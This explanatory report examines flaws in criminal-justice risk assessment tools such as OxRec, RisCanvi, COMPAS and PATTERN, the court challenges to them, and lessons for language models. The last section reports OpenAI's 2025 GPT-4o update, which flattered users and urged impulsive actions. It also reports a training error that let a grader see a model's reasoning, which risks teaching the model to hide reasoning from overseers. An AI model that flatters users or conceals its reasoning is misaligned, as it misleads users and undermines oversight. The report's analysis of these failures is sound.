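The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use such items only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the tool. The service had written that the neighbourhood score changes the result by an average of 0 to 2%. If that is right, the score does little harm to most people but is also hard to justify legally. The effect of the income item is unknown because the service never compared OxRec's accuracy with and without it.

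The inspectorate concluded that the service had not met the conditions and that its current use of the two items was therefore prohibited. In the five years after Van Dijck's warning, the service had taken no steps to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. State Secretary Van Bruggen (2026), however, told parliament that the service would investigate the two items and remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions.

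### What staff learned about their own judgement

Probation officers could have noticed odd scores because they collected information about each person before filling in OxRec. They could also depart from its result if they gave reasons. But their training discouraged them from relying on their own view. In a podcast, the service's training academy told them their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The academy also suggested that an officer who disagreed with OxRec could check whether the score was a point or two from the next category, and adjust the judgement accordingly.

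The software made it even harder to question a score. It showed the result just before asking for the officer's final judgement, and automatically copied the percentage and category into the report. It did not show the weights, so an officer could not see which facts had produced a high score. Officers who believed the podcast were also sure to give the scores more authority than they deserved. In the Dutch data, the published formula picks the riskier of two people in 68 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance, and nobody had tested the faulty version that officers were using.

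The final judgement matched OxRec in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement does not show how often officers deferred to the tool. Of the five officers the inspectors interviewed, some said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment or let it decide doubtful cases, while others said they could certainly depart from it.

The other 22% amounts to about 9,600 disagreements a year, which the service could have used as a warning. Sorting them by whether the person had been in prison might have revealed the swap as a pattern, with officers tending to rate prisoners higher than OxRec did and other people lower. The more officers adjusted their views to the score, the weaker this pattern would have become.

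### The pause

The inspectors told the heads of the three organisations that make up the probation service about their first findings in July 2025. The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 times between those dates, though the swap was gone for the last part of that period. A member of parliament asked why the service had not acted sooner. Van Bruggen answered in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) that a responsible pause required new working arrangements for many staff, which took time.

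Officers now estimate the risk with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check the result. The government wants to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements, and promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of its return.

The service still uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no errors in the code for their individual scores, but no one has tested two of the three on Dutch offenders. Their labels are also easy to misread. In one, STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, whereas in OxRec it starts at a 50% chance of any new offence. Officers see the STATIC-99R label and the points for each question, but not the percentage.

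It is unclear how much harm the OxRec errors did. Officials acknowledged in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that probation advice affects decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial, and the inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings. Van Bruggen knew of no case in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier punishment. But the government also says that nobody can reconstruct whether officers would have given different advice, so such a case would be very hard to prove.

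The scores are easier to reconstruct than the officers' reasoning. If the service has kept the answers that staff entered, it could run them through the correct formula and list the people whose category was wrong. The consultants who reviewed the US federal prison tool did this for everyone in custody. Such a list would not prove that a court had decided wrongly, but it would show people and their lawyers which cases to look at again.

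### Why RisCanvi's outcomes arrive so late

RisCanvi scores prisoners on 43 items. Twenty are fixed, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and the other 23 can change, such as level of education. Prison staff use the resulting rating of low, medium or high risk when they assess people for parole, changes in sentence conditions and rehabilitation programmes.

The outcome variable is return to prison for a new crime committed within five years of release. This avoids some of the problems with using arrests but makes the outcome slow to record. Someone released in December 2019 could not count as a success until December 2024. Officials also have to look up what each new sentence was for and when the crime took place, because some people return to prison for older crimes.

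The Catalan Department of Justice did this work by hand, and not regularly, because it lacked staff. RisCanvi's formula is therefore based on a small, old sample. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of 17,542 releases, which they describe as 17 times larger than the one used to build the current tool. This implies that the current tool is based on only about 1,000 releases.

Singh and Castillo got the larger dataset by turning the legal rules into a computer program. For each later case, the program ignores proceedings connected with the original sentence, finds the date of the earliest crime after release, and checks whether it falls within five years. Researchers at the department reviewed random samples of the results and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until it matched the researchers' decisions. They then checked it against the official labels for everyone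 released between 2010 and 2015.

The program saves labour but cannot shorten the wait for outcomes. If a person released in 2018 returned to prison in 2019, the outcome is known immediately, but if they stay out, it is not known until 2023. Recent data therefore include many people who returned to prison but nobody confirmed to have stayed out. Singh and Castillo trained their models on everyone released from 2010 to 2014, but only on those released from 2015 to 2018 who returned to prison. About 55% of the people in this training set returned, compared with 29% of the people released in 2019, whom they used to test the models. A model trained this way will tend to predict too many returns.

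### Two audits with different access

Two audits criticised RisCanvi in 2024. The Catalan government commissioned one from the data company Dribia, which could compare scores with what happened after release. Singh and Castillo report that Dribia found a high false negative rate and false positive rates that differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Dribia recommended replacing RisCanvi's formula with CatBoost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees.

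Eticas, which had also audited VioGén, did not have the department's internal data. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and prison staff and used published statistics on reoffending. It concluded that RisCanvi might be neither fair nor reliable, and that many of the prisoners it affected knew little about it. Interviews can show that people do not understand or trust a score, but measuring how many returning prisoners it missed requires individual records.

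Neither audit seems to have led to a new formula. Singh and Castillo still treat the logistic regression trained on the small sample as the version in use in 2026, and there appears to be no public account of a recalibration since the audits.

### Choosing among equally good models

Singh and Castillo propose a simpler replacement than Dribia's. Their models add up whole-number points for each item, under a rule that an improvement must never raise a person's score. Without such a rule, a model can penalise rehabilitation. If prisons give addiction treatment mainly to people with the worst addictions, treated people may return to prison more often than others, and a model could learn to add points for completing treatment. To prevent this, Singh and Castillo coded every item so that a higher value means a worse situation, and allowed no negative weights. An improvement therefore lowers the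 score, or leaves it unchanged if the item's weight is zero.

Many different sets of weights were about equally accurate. Among those whose error rate on the training data was within one percentage point of the best they had found, the researchers kept 78 models with small differences in error rates between groups. The weights differed considerably among these models, so a prisoner's rating could depend on which one the department chose.

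Such models agree more often when they make the same mistakes. If ten models are all wrong about the same 30% of people, they always agree. If each is still wrong about 30% of people but the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible, three models are wrong about each person and seven are right. Then 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs of models disagree, so two models picked at random agree only 53% of the time. Singh and Castillo proved a general version of this lower limit on agreement. Their own models agreed much more often, 91% of the time on average, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019.

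For the rest, they propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models produces. If 77 models predict a return to prison and one does not, the person counts as low risk. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The rule keeps the protection for rehabilitation, because if progress cannot raise a prisoner's score in any model, it cannot raise the lowest score either. But adding a model can only lower a person's score or leave it the same, so when the department decides how many models to keep, it is also making a policy choice about leniency.

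### More people caught, more people wrongly flagged

The results for people released in 2019, converted to 1,000 releases of which 290 end in a return to prison, look like this:

| | Returned, flagged | Returned, missed | Did not return, flagged | Did not return, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 46 | 244 | 37 | 673 |
| CatBoost | 255 | 35 | 331 | 379 |
| One simple model | 241 | 49 | 305 | 405 |
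| Lowest risk of 78 models | 200 | 90 | 197 | 513 |

RisCanvi fails to flag 84% of the people who return and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. The proposed lowest-risk rule would lower the first rate to 31% but raise the second to 28%. It would flag 154 more people who return and 160 more who do not, so overall accuracy would stay about the same, at 71.2% compared with 71.5% for RisCanvi.

Singh and Castillo nevertheless call their models significantly more accurate, because balanced accuracy rises from 55% to 71%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of returning prisoners whom the tool flags and the share of other prisoners whom it does not flag. Since fewer prisoners return than stay out, each one who returns counts about 2.4 times as much as each one who does not. Whether the proposal is an improvement depends on accepting something like that weighting, since someone who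 thinks a wrong flag does as much harm as a missed return would see almost no difference between the two tools.

Part of the change could also come from a lower cut point. RisCanvi flags 8% of people, and the proposal flags 40%. If the department lowered RisCanvi's cut point until it also flagged 40%, the tool would also miss fewer people who return to prison. Singh and Castillo do not report that comparison, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from the better data and weights.

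For prisoners, the name "lowest-risk" is misleading. The rule wrongly flags 108 fewer people per 1,000 than just one of the new models would, but nearly five times as many as the tool in use today. If flagged people are denied parole, an extra 160 people in every 1,000 could stay in prison longer although they would not have come back. Officials also do not always treat the score as only advice. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of prosecutors who opposed a prisoner's release by citing a high RisCanvi score that staff had already lowered, with reasons.

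The public gains only if a flag leads to action that prevents crime. Delaying release postpones the risk, and supervision or treatment may reduce it, but the study did not test what staff would do with the new scores. If a flag led to help with housing or addiction, 160 unnecessary offers might be worth making to reach 154 more people who would otherwise return. But Singh and Castillo do not want RisCanvi to guide rehabilitation, because predicting who will return does not show which programme would help.

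The proposal seems to spread errors more evenly. The largest gap in false positive rates between any two groups was 0.5 percentage points among the 2019 releases, compared with 7.5 for RisCanvi. But the gap was 14.2 points in the data used to build the models, so the department should test the result on another year before relying on it.

### How the errors escaped notice

The Dutch service could have found the swap without any data on reoffending, by calculating the published formula by hand for two people who differed only in time in prison and comparing the answers with the software's. According to the inspectorate, the service had too few software tests to catch the error. By contrast, the yearly review of the US federal prison tool began by comparing the code with its specification and found its first errors within a year.

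Publishing the formula may even have given false reassurance. Fazel and colleagues called OxRec, to their knowledge, the most transparently reported risk assessment tool to date. In 2020 a member of parliament asked how well the service understood the tool's source code. Dekker replied that the service had insight into the algorithm because the developers had worked openly and published their methods. This answer was about the published formula, but by then the service's own code had been running a different calculation for two years.

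Nobody in the Dutch service was responsible for checking the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, advice about maintenance was ad hoc, and the directors made decisions jointly. The service had considered the science when it chose OxRec, but it had no plan for testing the tool again. In Catalonia, the Department of Justice owned the tool but had too few people to label outcomes regularly.

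The people with the most reason to complain could not see the errors. A suspect who is given a 39% risk when the correct figure is 34% cannot tell that it is wrong, and both figures are consistent with reoffending or not reoffending. Such an error shows up only when someone compares many scores with outcomes. Probation officers often do not find out whether someone they advised on went on to reoffend, and in Catalonia neither prisoners nor the staff who assess them usually see the scoring rule.

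Waiting for outcomes explains less of the delay in the Netherlands than in Catalonia. OxRec predicts reoffending over two years, so the service could have begun checking its first scores in about 2021. The swap would probably have shown up as more reoffending than predicted among prisoners and less than predicted among everyone else. The Catalan department has to wait five years for a full test, but it could get a warning sooner because most people who reoffend do so within a year of release. If many people with low scores are already returning to prison by then, the department can start looking for the cause.

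## Who can contest a tool, and which challenges changed anything?

Defendants and prisoners can challenge a risk score in court. Only one of the three best-documented challenges succeeded, and even then the judge did not order the tool withdrawn. Public hearings, new statutes and decisions by the agencies themselves have done more to change tools or end their use.

### Loomis and the secret weights

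Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to be used to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in prison.

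Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the courts. He could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, but not how COMPAS weighted the answers, because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that this was enough access, since he could correct a wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

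That kind of access helps only when the error is in the answers. A defendant could use it to find a miscounted arrest, but not a doubled weight like the one in PATTERN or a swapped formula like the one in OxRec.

Secrecy also hindered Loomis's complaint that COMPAS took his sex into account. He believed the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared him with other men. The court did not decide who was right. The court accepted the use of sex because doing so made predictions more accurate, and noted that Loomis had not brought a constitutional equal protection claim.

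Loomis's remaining argument was that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the outcome, and told judges to explain what other factors supported a sentence. But Loomis's judge had said after the sentencing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, so the court upheld it. A defendant in this position has to contradict the judge's account of what mattered. Requiring judges to give independent reasons may make that harder, because each reason is further evidence that the score was not decisive.

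The ruling did change what judges read. Reports with COMPAS scores must now warn them that:

- the company has kept the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minorities as higher risk
- nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and any tool needs constant monitoring as populations change
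- COMPAS was designed for corrections staff, not for sentencing

Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, so by the time of the ruling it had gone four years without a local validation. The warning about race is based partly on ProPublica's analysis, which had come out less than two months before the ruling. A judge who sees an 8 out of 10 learns from the warnings that the score might be wrong, but not whether it is more likely to be too high or too low, or by how much.

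The company treated the case as a victory. The full title of equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* says that the court "affirms" the use of COMPAS in sentencing, but the judges wrote that they were in no position to assess the scientific reliability of the research on either side.

### Ewert and the duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. By the time the court decided his case, Ewert had spent more than 30 years in custody.

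Canada's prison service must by law take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that this duty covers test results and that the service had breached it. The service had known for years of concerns that its tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners and could have done the research, but it kept using the tools without checking them.

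Ewert's constitutional claims failed on the same facts. He had to prove that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners and led to harsher treatment, or that they had no rational connection to the government's aims. No one had done the research that might have shown this, so the lack of evidence that counted against the prison service under the statute counted against him here.

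The two dissenting judges thought the statute required only accurate records of each prisoner's test results. On that reading, a Canadian prisoner would have had much the same protection as Loomis, who could correct the facts used to calculate his score but not question the formula.

Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the law. The court did not ban the tools. To keep using them for Indigenous prisoners, the service had to research whether the tools worked differently for that group, and it might have to stop if they did, but the judgment set no deadline. Four years later, the Auditor General of Canada reported that the service was still placing Indigenous and Black prisoners at higher security levels on admission at about twice the average rate of other groups. That audit looked mainly at a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale, so it does not show what happened to the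 five tools in Ewert's case. There appears to be no full public account of which of the five the service still uses for Indigenous prisoners, or on what evidence.

Few prisoners could bring such a case. *Ewert v. Canada*, Hill and Wolfe's article on the judgment, describes the prison system as so opaque that only litigation like this offers a glimpse of how it makes decisions. Emily Hill had appeared in the case for Aboriginal Legal Services, one of the outside groups that took part.

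### Delorenzo and the published formula

Unlike Loomis, Frank Delorenzo, a US federal prisoner, could see how his risk score was calculated, because the government publishes PATTERN's items, weights and cut points. He could therefore work out the best score he could reach before his release. Even if he took every available programme, he would end up at medium risk, and his credits, which had reached 290 days by March 2024, would not count towards an earlier release.

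In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), Delorenzo sued without a lawyer in the United States District Court for the Western District of Virginia. The government argued that his case was premature, partly because he did not have a low score and could not get one. The judge called this argument fallacious, since his inability to get a low score was exactly what he was complaining about, but rejected all four of his claims.

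In one claim, Delorenzo challenged PATTERN's definition of a violent offence. PATTERN adds five points for a violent offence, and it lists his crime, conspiracy to commit robbery, as one. He pointed out that the US Supreme Court does not treat this conspiracy as a "crime of violence" under a federal firearms law. The judge replied that a tool can use its own definition if that definition helps predict reoffending. The five points raised Delorenzo's general score from 50, which is medium risk, to 55, the lowest score that counts as high risk.

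He also relied on the First Step Act's promise that prisoners at every level will have a "meaningful opportunity" to lower their classification. The judge found that he had one, because he was one point from medium risk and could lose that point by completing one work programme. But the opinion also describes his violent score of 40 as in the high range, and the higher of the two categories counts. If that score stayed high, taking a point off the general score would not have lowered his classification. Even at medium risk, he could not have applied his credits in the ordinary way. The judge answered that the Act promises a chance to lower the classification, not the sentence.

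Delorenzo's objection to fixed factors, such as criminal history, failed because the Act requires the tool to include factors a prisoner can change but does not say how much they must count. The court noted that ten of the 15 items can change. But criminal history can add 40 points, twice what programmes, drug treatment and a diploma can take off together. His last claim, that the Bureau had not given him enough programmes or incentives, failed because he had taken six programmes in 2022 and could not name a policy the Bureau had broken.

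| | Loomis | Ewert | Delorenzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he could see | His answers and scores | The research behind the tools, which had mostly left out Indigenous people | Every item, weight and cut point |
| What he had to show | That using the score made his sentencing unfair | That the agency had not taken reasonable steps to check the tools | That the tool broke the terms of the Act |
| What he won | Nothing for himself, but warnings for later cases | A declaration that the agency had broken the law | Nothing |

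Delorenzo knew more about his tool than the other challengers knew about theirs, but his challenge achieved the least. Seeing a formula helps a challenger only if some law sets a standard that the formula can fail. Ewert could rely on such a law, and it made the agency responsible for checking the tool.

### Laws that open a tool or require a test

In 2019, Idaho passed a law that opens the records used to build or validate a pretrial tool to the public and lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores. Nobody can cite trade secrets to block a request for this information in a court case. Legislators dropped a requirement in an earlier draft that tools be proven free of bias. The law covers only pretrial tools, so it would not help a defendant like Loomis, who challenged a score used at sentencing.

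California's SB 36, from the same year, required pretrial agencies to validate their tools by July 2021 and to do it again at least every three years. They must measure accuracy and any bias by sex, race or ethnicity, and publish the items and weights. This would catch many of the faults that the yearly reviews found in PATTERN. But the law sets no minimum level of accuracy and doesn't say how large a racial difference is too large, so an agency can publish a poor result and keep the tool. Californians could also reject a law outright, as they did in 2020 when they voted down SB 10, which would have replaced money bail with risk assessment across the state.

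A separate California law requires the state's technology department to list high-risk automated systems in government. In 2025 the department reported that it knew of none. A year later it listed six, according to BizPac Review (2026), a partisan outlet relaying reporting by the news site CalMatters. One was the California Static Risk Assessment, which the prison system uses to predict reoffending. The tool dates from 2009, so the department had missed it in 2025. An inventory that relies on agencies to report their own systems will miss any they do not consider high-risk.

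Critics in Pennsylvania challenged a tool before it was adopted. A 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to design a risk assessment tool for judges, and early drafts would have shown judges a risk category. At public hearings in 2018, opponents objected that the tool was inaccurate and would make racial disparities worse. They could use the commission's own development reports, and they did not have to prove that the tool had harmed any particular person. The commission postponed its vote and rewrote the proposal. The version it adopted in 2019 flags people with unusually high or low scores as cases in which the judge may want more information, but does not show the judge the score. None of the three court cases led to a change this large. The new version still depends on predictions that are accurate enough to pick the right cases for a closer look.

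The European Union's AI Act combines several of these approaches. It classes many systems that police use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk and imposes duties on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Under the original text, public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The Act may not cover some tools at all, because it applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and it is debatable whether that includes a short list of points that someone can add up by hand.

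### Ontario, the Council on Criminal Justice and a pilot in Michigan

Canada has no equivalent. The Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform agency, published its final report on AI in criminal justice in October 2026, after hearing from more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The report says no Canadian government has passed laws on how police or criminal courts use AI. Its 29 recommendations, grouped by theme in the commission's *Project Overview*, include provincial legislation, a public register of AI systems and a dedicated supervisory body.

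Several of the proposals would have helped the challengers in the court cases. The commission wants agencies to disclose the systems they use, assess their impact and audit them continuously, so that defendants would not have to discover untested tools on their own. It also wants more money for legal aid lawyers who face AI evidence, and a centre at Legal Aid Ontario to support test cases (So, 2026, *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*). Ontario has not enacted any of this so far, and a provincial law would not govern the federal prisons where Ewert was held.

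In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organisation, has published work for the agencies that buy the tools. *An AI taxonomy for criminal justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a review for the Council, found little shared understanding of how different AI tools work. In September 2026 the Council published three case studies that take agencies step by step through deciding whether to adopt an AI tool, including one on tools that classify state prisoners. The examples are hypothetical and do not rate any product (Council on Criminal Justice, *Critical Case Studies*, 2026). The case studies can help a careful agency ask better questions, but they give prisoners no rights they could enforce.

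The same questions will soon arise in Michigan's prisons. The state was due to start a trial of a security classification system, built with the non-profit technology organisation Recidiviz, at some of its men's prisons on 1 December 2026. A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move and which courses he can take. Officials expect the system to make predictions of future violence about 30% more accurate, but Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement does not explain how they calculated this figure.

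The 30% figure could describe very different tools. If the old system had an AUC of 0.60, a 30% higher AUC would be 0.78, which is better than most tools in use. If the 30% instead applies to the old system's margin over chance, which is 0.50, the AUC would rise only to 0.63, because that margin was just 0.10. Outsiders cannot check the claim until the state publishes the measure, the outcome variable and the test data.

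### Tools that agencies gave up

Chicago's police used their Strategic Subject List to estimate how likely people were to be involved in a shooting, as either victim or shooter. Nearly 400,000 people eventually had scores. Combining the two roles made the list hard to use well, because a likely victim needs protection and a likely shooter might need watching. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, studied 426 people on the first version. They were no more likely than a comparison group to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to look for suspects.

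The department ended the programme in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general listed the problems: unreliable scores, poorly trained officers, weak controls on who could see the data, and no long-term plan for maintaining the models. The scores had also used arrests that never led to a conviction. No court had ordered the closure, and the people on the list had little chance to bring it about, since the police did not tell most of them their scores.

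Durham's police said they dropped HART, their machine learning tool, because keeping the model up to date took too many resources. This reason also bears on the tool's accuracy, because a model that nobody updates gets less accurate as policing and the population change. A force that lacks the resources to maintain a tool cannot safely use it, even if it worked well when it was introduced.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group, had promoted pretrial tools for years as a replacement for money bail and had helped to develop the CPAT in Colorado. In February 2020 it objected to such tools on principle, announcing that it no longer saw a place for them in a fair pretrial system because they rely on data shaped by racial inequality in policing and the courts. It presented no new test of accuracy, but had changed its judgement of evidence that was mostly already public. The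 reversal strengthened opponents' case but did not bind any court.

### Should agencies repair these tools or drop them?

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make the most systematic case for dropping these tools. They object to all systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They identify seven recurring faults and find them in eight prominent examples, including COMPAS. They argue that better engineering cannot fully remove these faults, so developers should have to show that a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

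Most of the seven faults have already appeared in the tools described here. But a judge who decides without a tool also has to guess what a defendant will do, and some of the same objections apply to that guess.

| Objection to predictive tools | Does a judge without a tool avoid it? |
|---|---|
| A good prediction need not lead to a good decision | No |
| The recorded outcome differs from what people care about | Partly: a judge can think about crime itself, but rarely hears about crimes that the police miss |
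| The cases used to build the tool differ from the cases it scores | Partly: a judge's experience is local, but covers fewer cases |
| Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately | No |
| Error rates differ between groups, and no formula fully fixes this | No: the conflict arises for any estimate of risk |
| People cannot effectively contest the result | Partly: a judge gives reasons, but nobody can inspect how much each one counted |
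| People can adapt their behaviour to the measure | Partly: a defendant can also try to impress a judge |

The answers in the right-hand column suggest that a tool's faults are a strong reason to distrust it, but not enough to show that a court would do better without it. Showing that requires comparing the tool with the judge.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors trained an algorithm on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict missed hearings. To get around the selective labels problem, they used the fact that some judges release more people than others.

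Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 15 of them miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 80, and 12 of them miss a hearing. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest to jail. If six of those ten missed a hearing, only nine of the remaining 80 did. Following the algorithm would therefore release as many people as the strict judge did, with a quarter fewer missing a hearing.

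For the city as a whole, they also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They calculated that releasing people in order of predicted risk could cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed hearings. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released missed a hearing. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing arrests for violence and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

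The simulation by Kleinberg and his colleagues is good evidence that judges make mistakes an algorithm could predict. It is much weaker evidence for giving judges a tool, because it assumes that the algorithm's ranking determines who is released. Real judges can ignore the ranking, as New York's judges do with most release recommendations in violent felony cases. In Dane County's randomised trial, seeing the score did not measurably improve decisions. Kleinberg and his colleagues also tested a more complex model than the points scores that courts mostly use, and they measured its performance against recorded outcomes, so any faults in those records carry over into the results.

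A court that drops its tool can use a rule based on the charge instead of relying on intuition. New York's 2020 bail reform required release for most people charged with misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, whatever their predicted risk. In 2023, researchers at John Jay College estimated that 44% of people released because of this rule were rearrested within two years, compared with 50% of similar people who had faced bail or detention before the reform. The study was not a randomised trial, and results were worse for people with a recent earlier case. But it suggests that for many minor charges, courts can stop using predictions without reducing public safety.

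The case for dropping the tools is therefore strongest where a simple rule can replace them, and where a high score leads to prison rather than help. An expert report described in Legal Futures' *AI tools “too biased” for sentencing decisions* similarly called the tools unsuitable for deciding whether to imprison or release people. Repairing the tools makes more sense for decisions that officials must make case by case anyway, such as how closely to supervise someone on probation. Even there, an agency should have to show that its staff decide better with the score than without it, and almost no agency has run a trial to test this.

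## Which lessons hold for more capable AI systems?

Large language models, which write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks, are far more complex than risk assessment tools, and nobody can recompute their answers by hand. But events in 2025 and 2026 provide a test of four lessons from the older tools. Most hold up well, but the proof that fairness measures conflict applies only to systems that sort cases into categories or score them for risk.

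### Checking a system against its training signal cannot show that the signal is wrong

Revalidation could not show that arrests were a poor measure of crime, because it used arrests to judge whether predictions were correct. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar problem in April 2025 when it used users' approval to measure the quality of the chatbot's answers.

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which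 had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launch, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard test questions, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. That trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training.

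This can mislead. Suppose the old and new versions of an AI system each have 1,000 conversations, including 100 in which the user describes a bad plan. The old version points out the problems, while the new one praises the plan.

| Thumbs up | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary conversations | 720 | 720 |
| 100 conversations about a bad plan | 60 | 80 |
| **All conversations** | **78%** | **80%** |

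The new version scores two points higher, although its only change is that it now gives bad advice. A trial with a million conversations would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. Two days of monitoring, including user feedback, made the fault clear. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

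In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a bit like replacing rearrest with reconviction. The new signal may be better, but a person can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who never disagrees. In its later account, OpenAI promised broader changes. It would add tests for flattery, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and sometimes run an extra trial with volunteers.

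The lesson holds, but a separate test helps only if it measures the thing that has gone wrong. OpenAI's standard test questions did not depend on the thumbs buttons, yet they also missed the fault. The expert testers had an advantage because they could notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure.

OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's flattery within a week, while the swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, stayed in use for more than seven years. OpenAI could replace the model for all users at once, and the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations. A harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, could take much longer to detect.

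### The system in use can differ from the one people approved

Staff scored US federal prisoners using misprinted point values, and Dutch probation officers used software that did not match the published formula. Such mismatches can arise in more places with a language model, because its behaviour depends on the training code, the reward signals, the system prompt and anything the product has stored about the user.

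Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an error of this kind when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Models like this write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If training also rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to leave out whatever would look bad. Anthropic therefore meant to hide the reasoning from the code that graded the model, but the code had access to it in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (graded attempts at a task). The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already in public use.

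As with OxRec, someone could find this error by comparing the code with the design, while tests of the model's answers might show nothing unusual. But the error's effect is much harder to measure. The reviewers of the federal prison tool could refit its weights and count the people whose risk category changed. To do the same for Claude, Anthropic would have to repeat the training without the error, which would be very expensive, and then compare two models that can each give endlessly varied answers. The 8% is a share of training episodes, not the share of Claude's reasoning that is misleading. The effect could be negligible, or it could extend to tasks outside those episodes.

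Changes that work well separately can also cause a fault when combined. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to a model independently and then combines them, and in the GPT-4o update each change had looked beneficial. For example, a flattering answer might lose four points to a candid one on the main reward signal but gain two points from each of three new signals. The candid answer would still score two points higher with any one of the new signals added, but the flattering answer would score two points higher with all three. OpenAI tested the combined model, but it had no measure of flattery and so had little chance of finding this kind of problem.

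Such changes can happen without a change in the model's name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o under that name in its first year. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, and later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. A researcher who tested "GPT-4o" in March would have tested a different system from the one people used at the end of April. Evaluators therefore need to record the exact version and system prompt, or nobody can tell whether their results still apply.

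### An outside audit needs access and someone with a duty to respond

In Catalonia, one auditor had access to individual records and could measure how many returning prisoners RisCanvi missed. The other had to rely on interviews and published statistics. Neither audit seems to have led to a new formula. Reviewers of the US federal prison tool had open data, and a law required the government to review the tool every year and publish the results.

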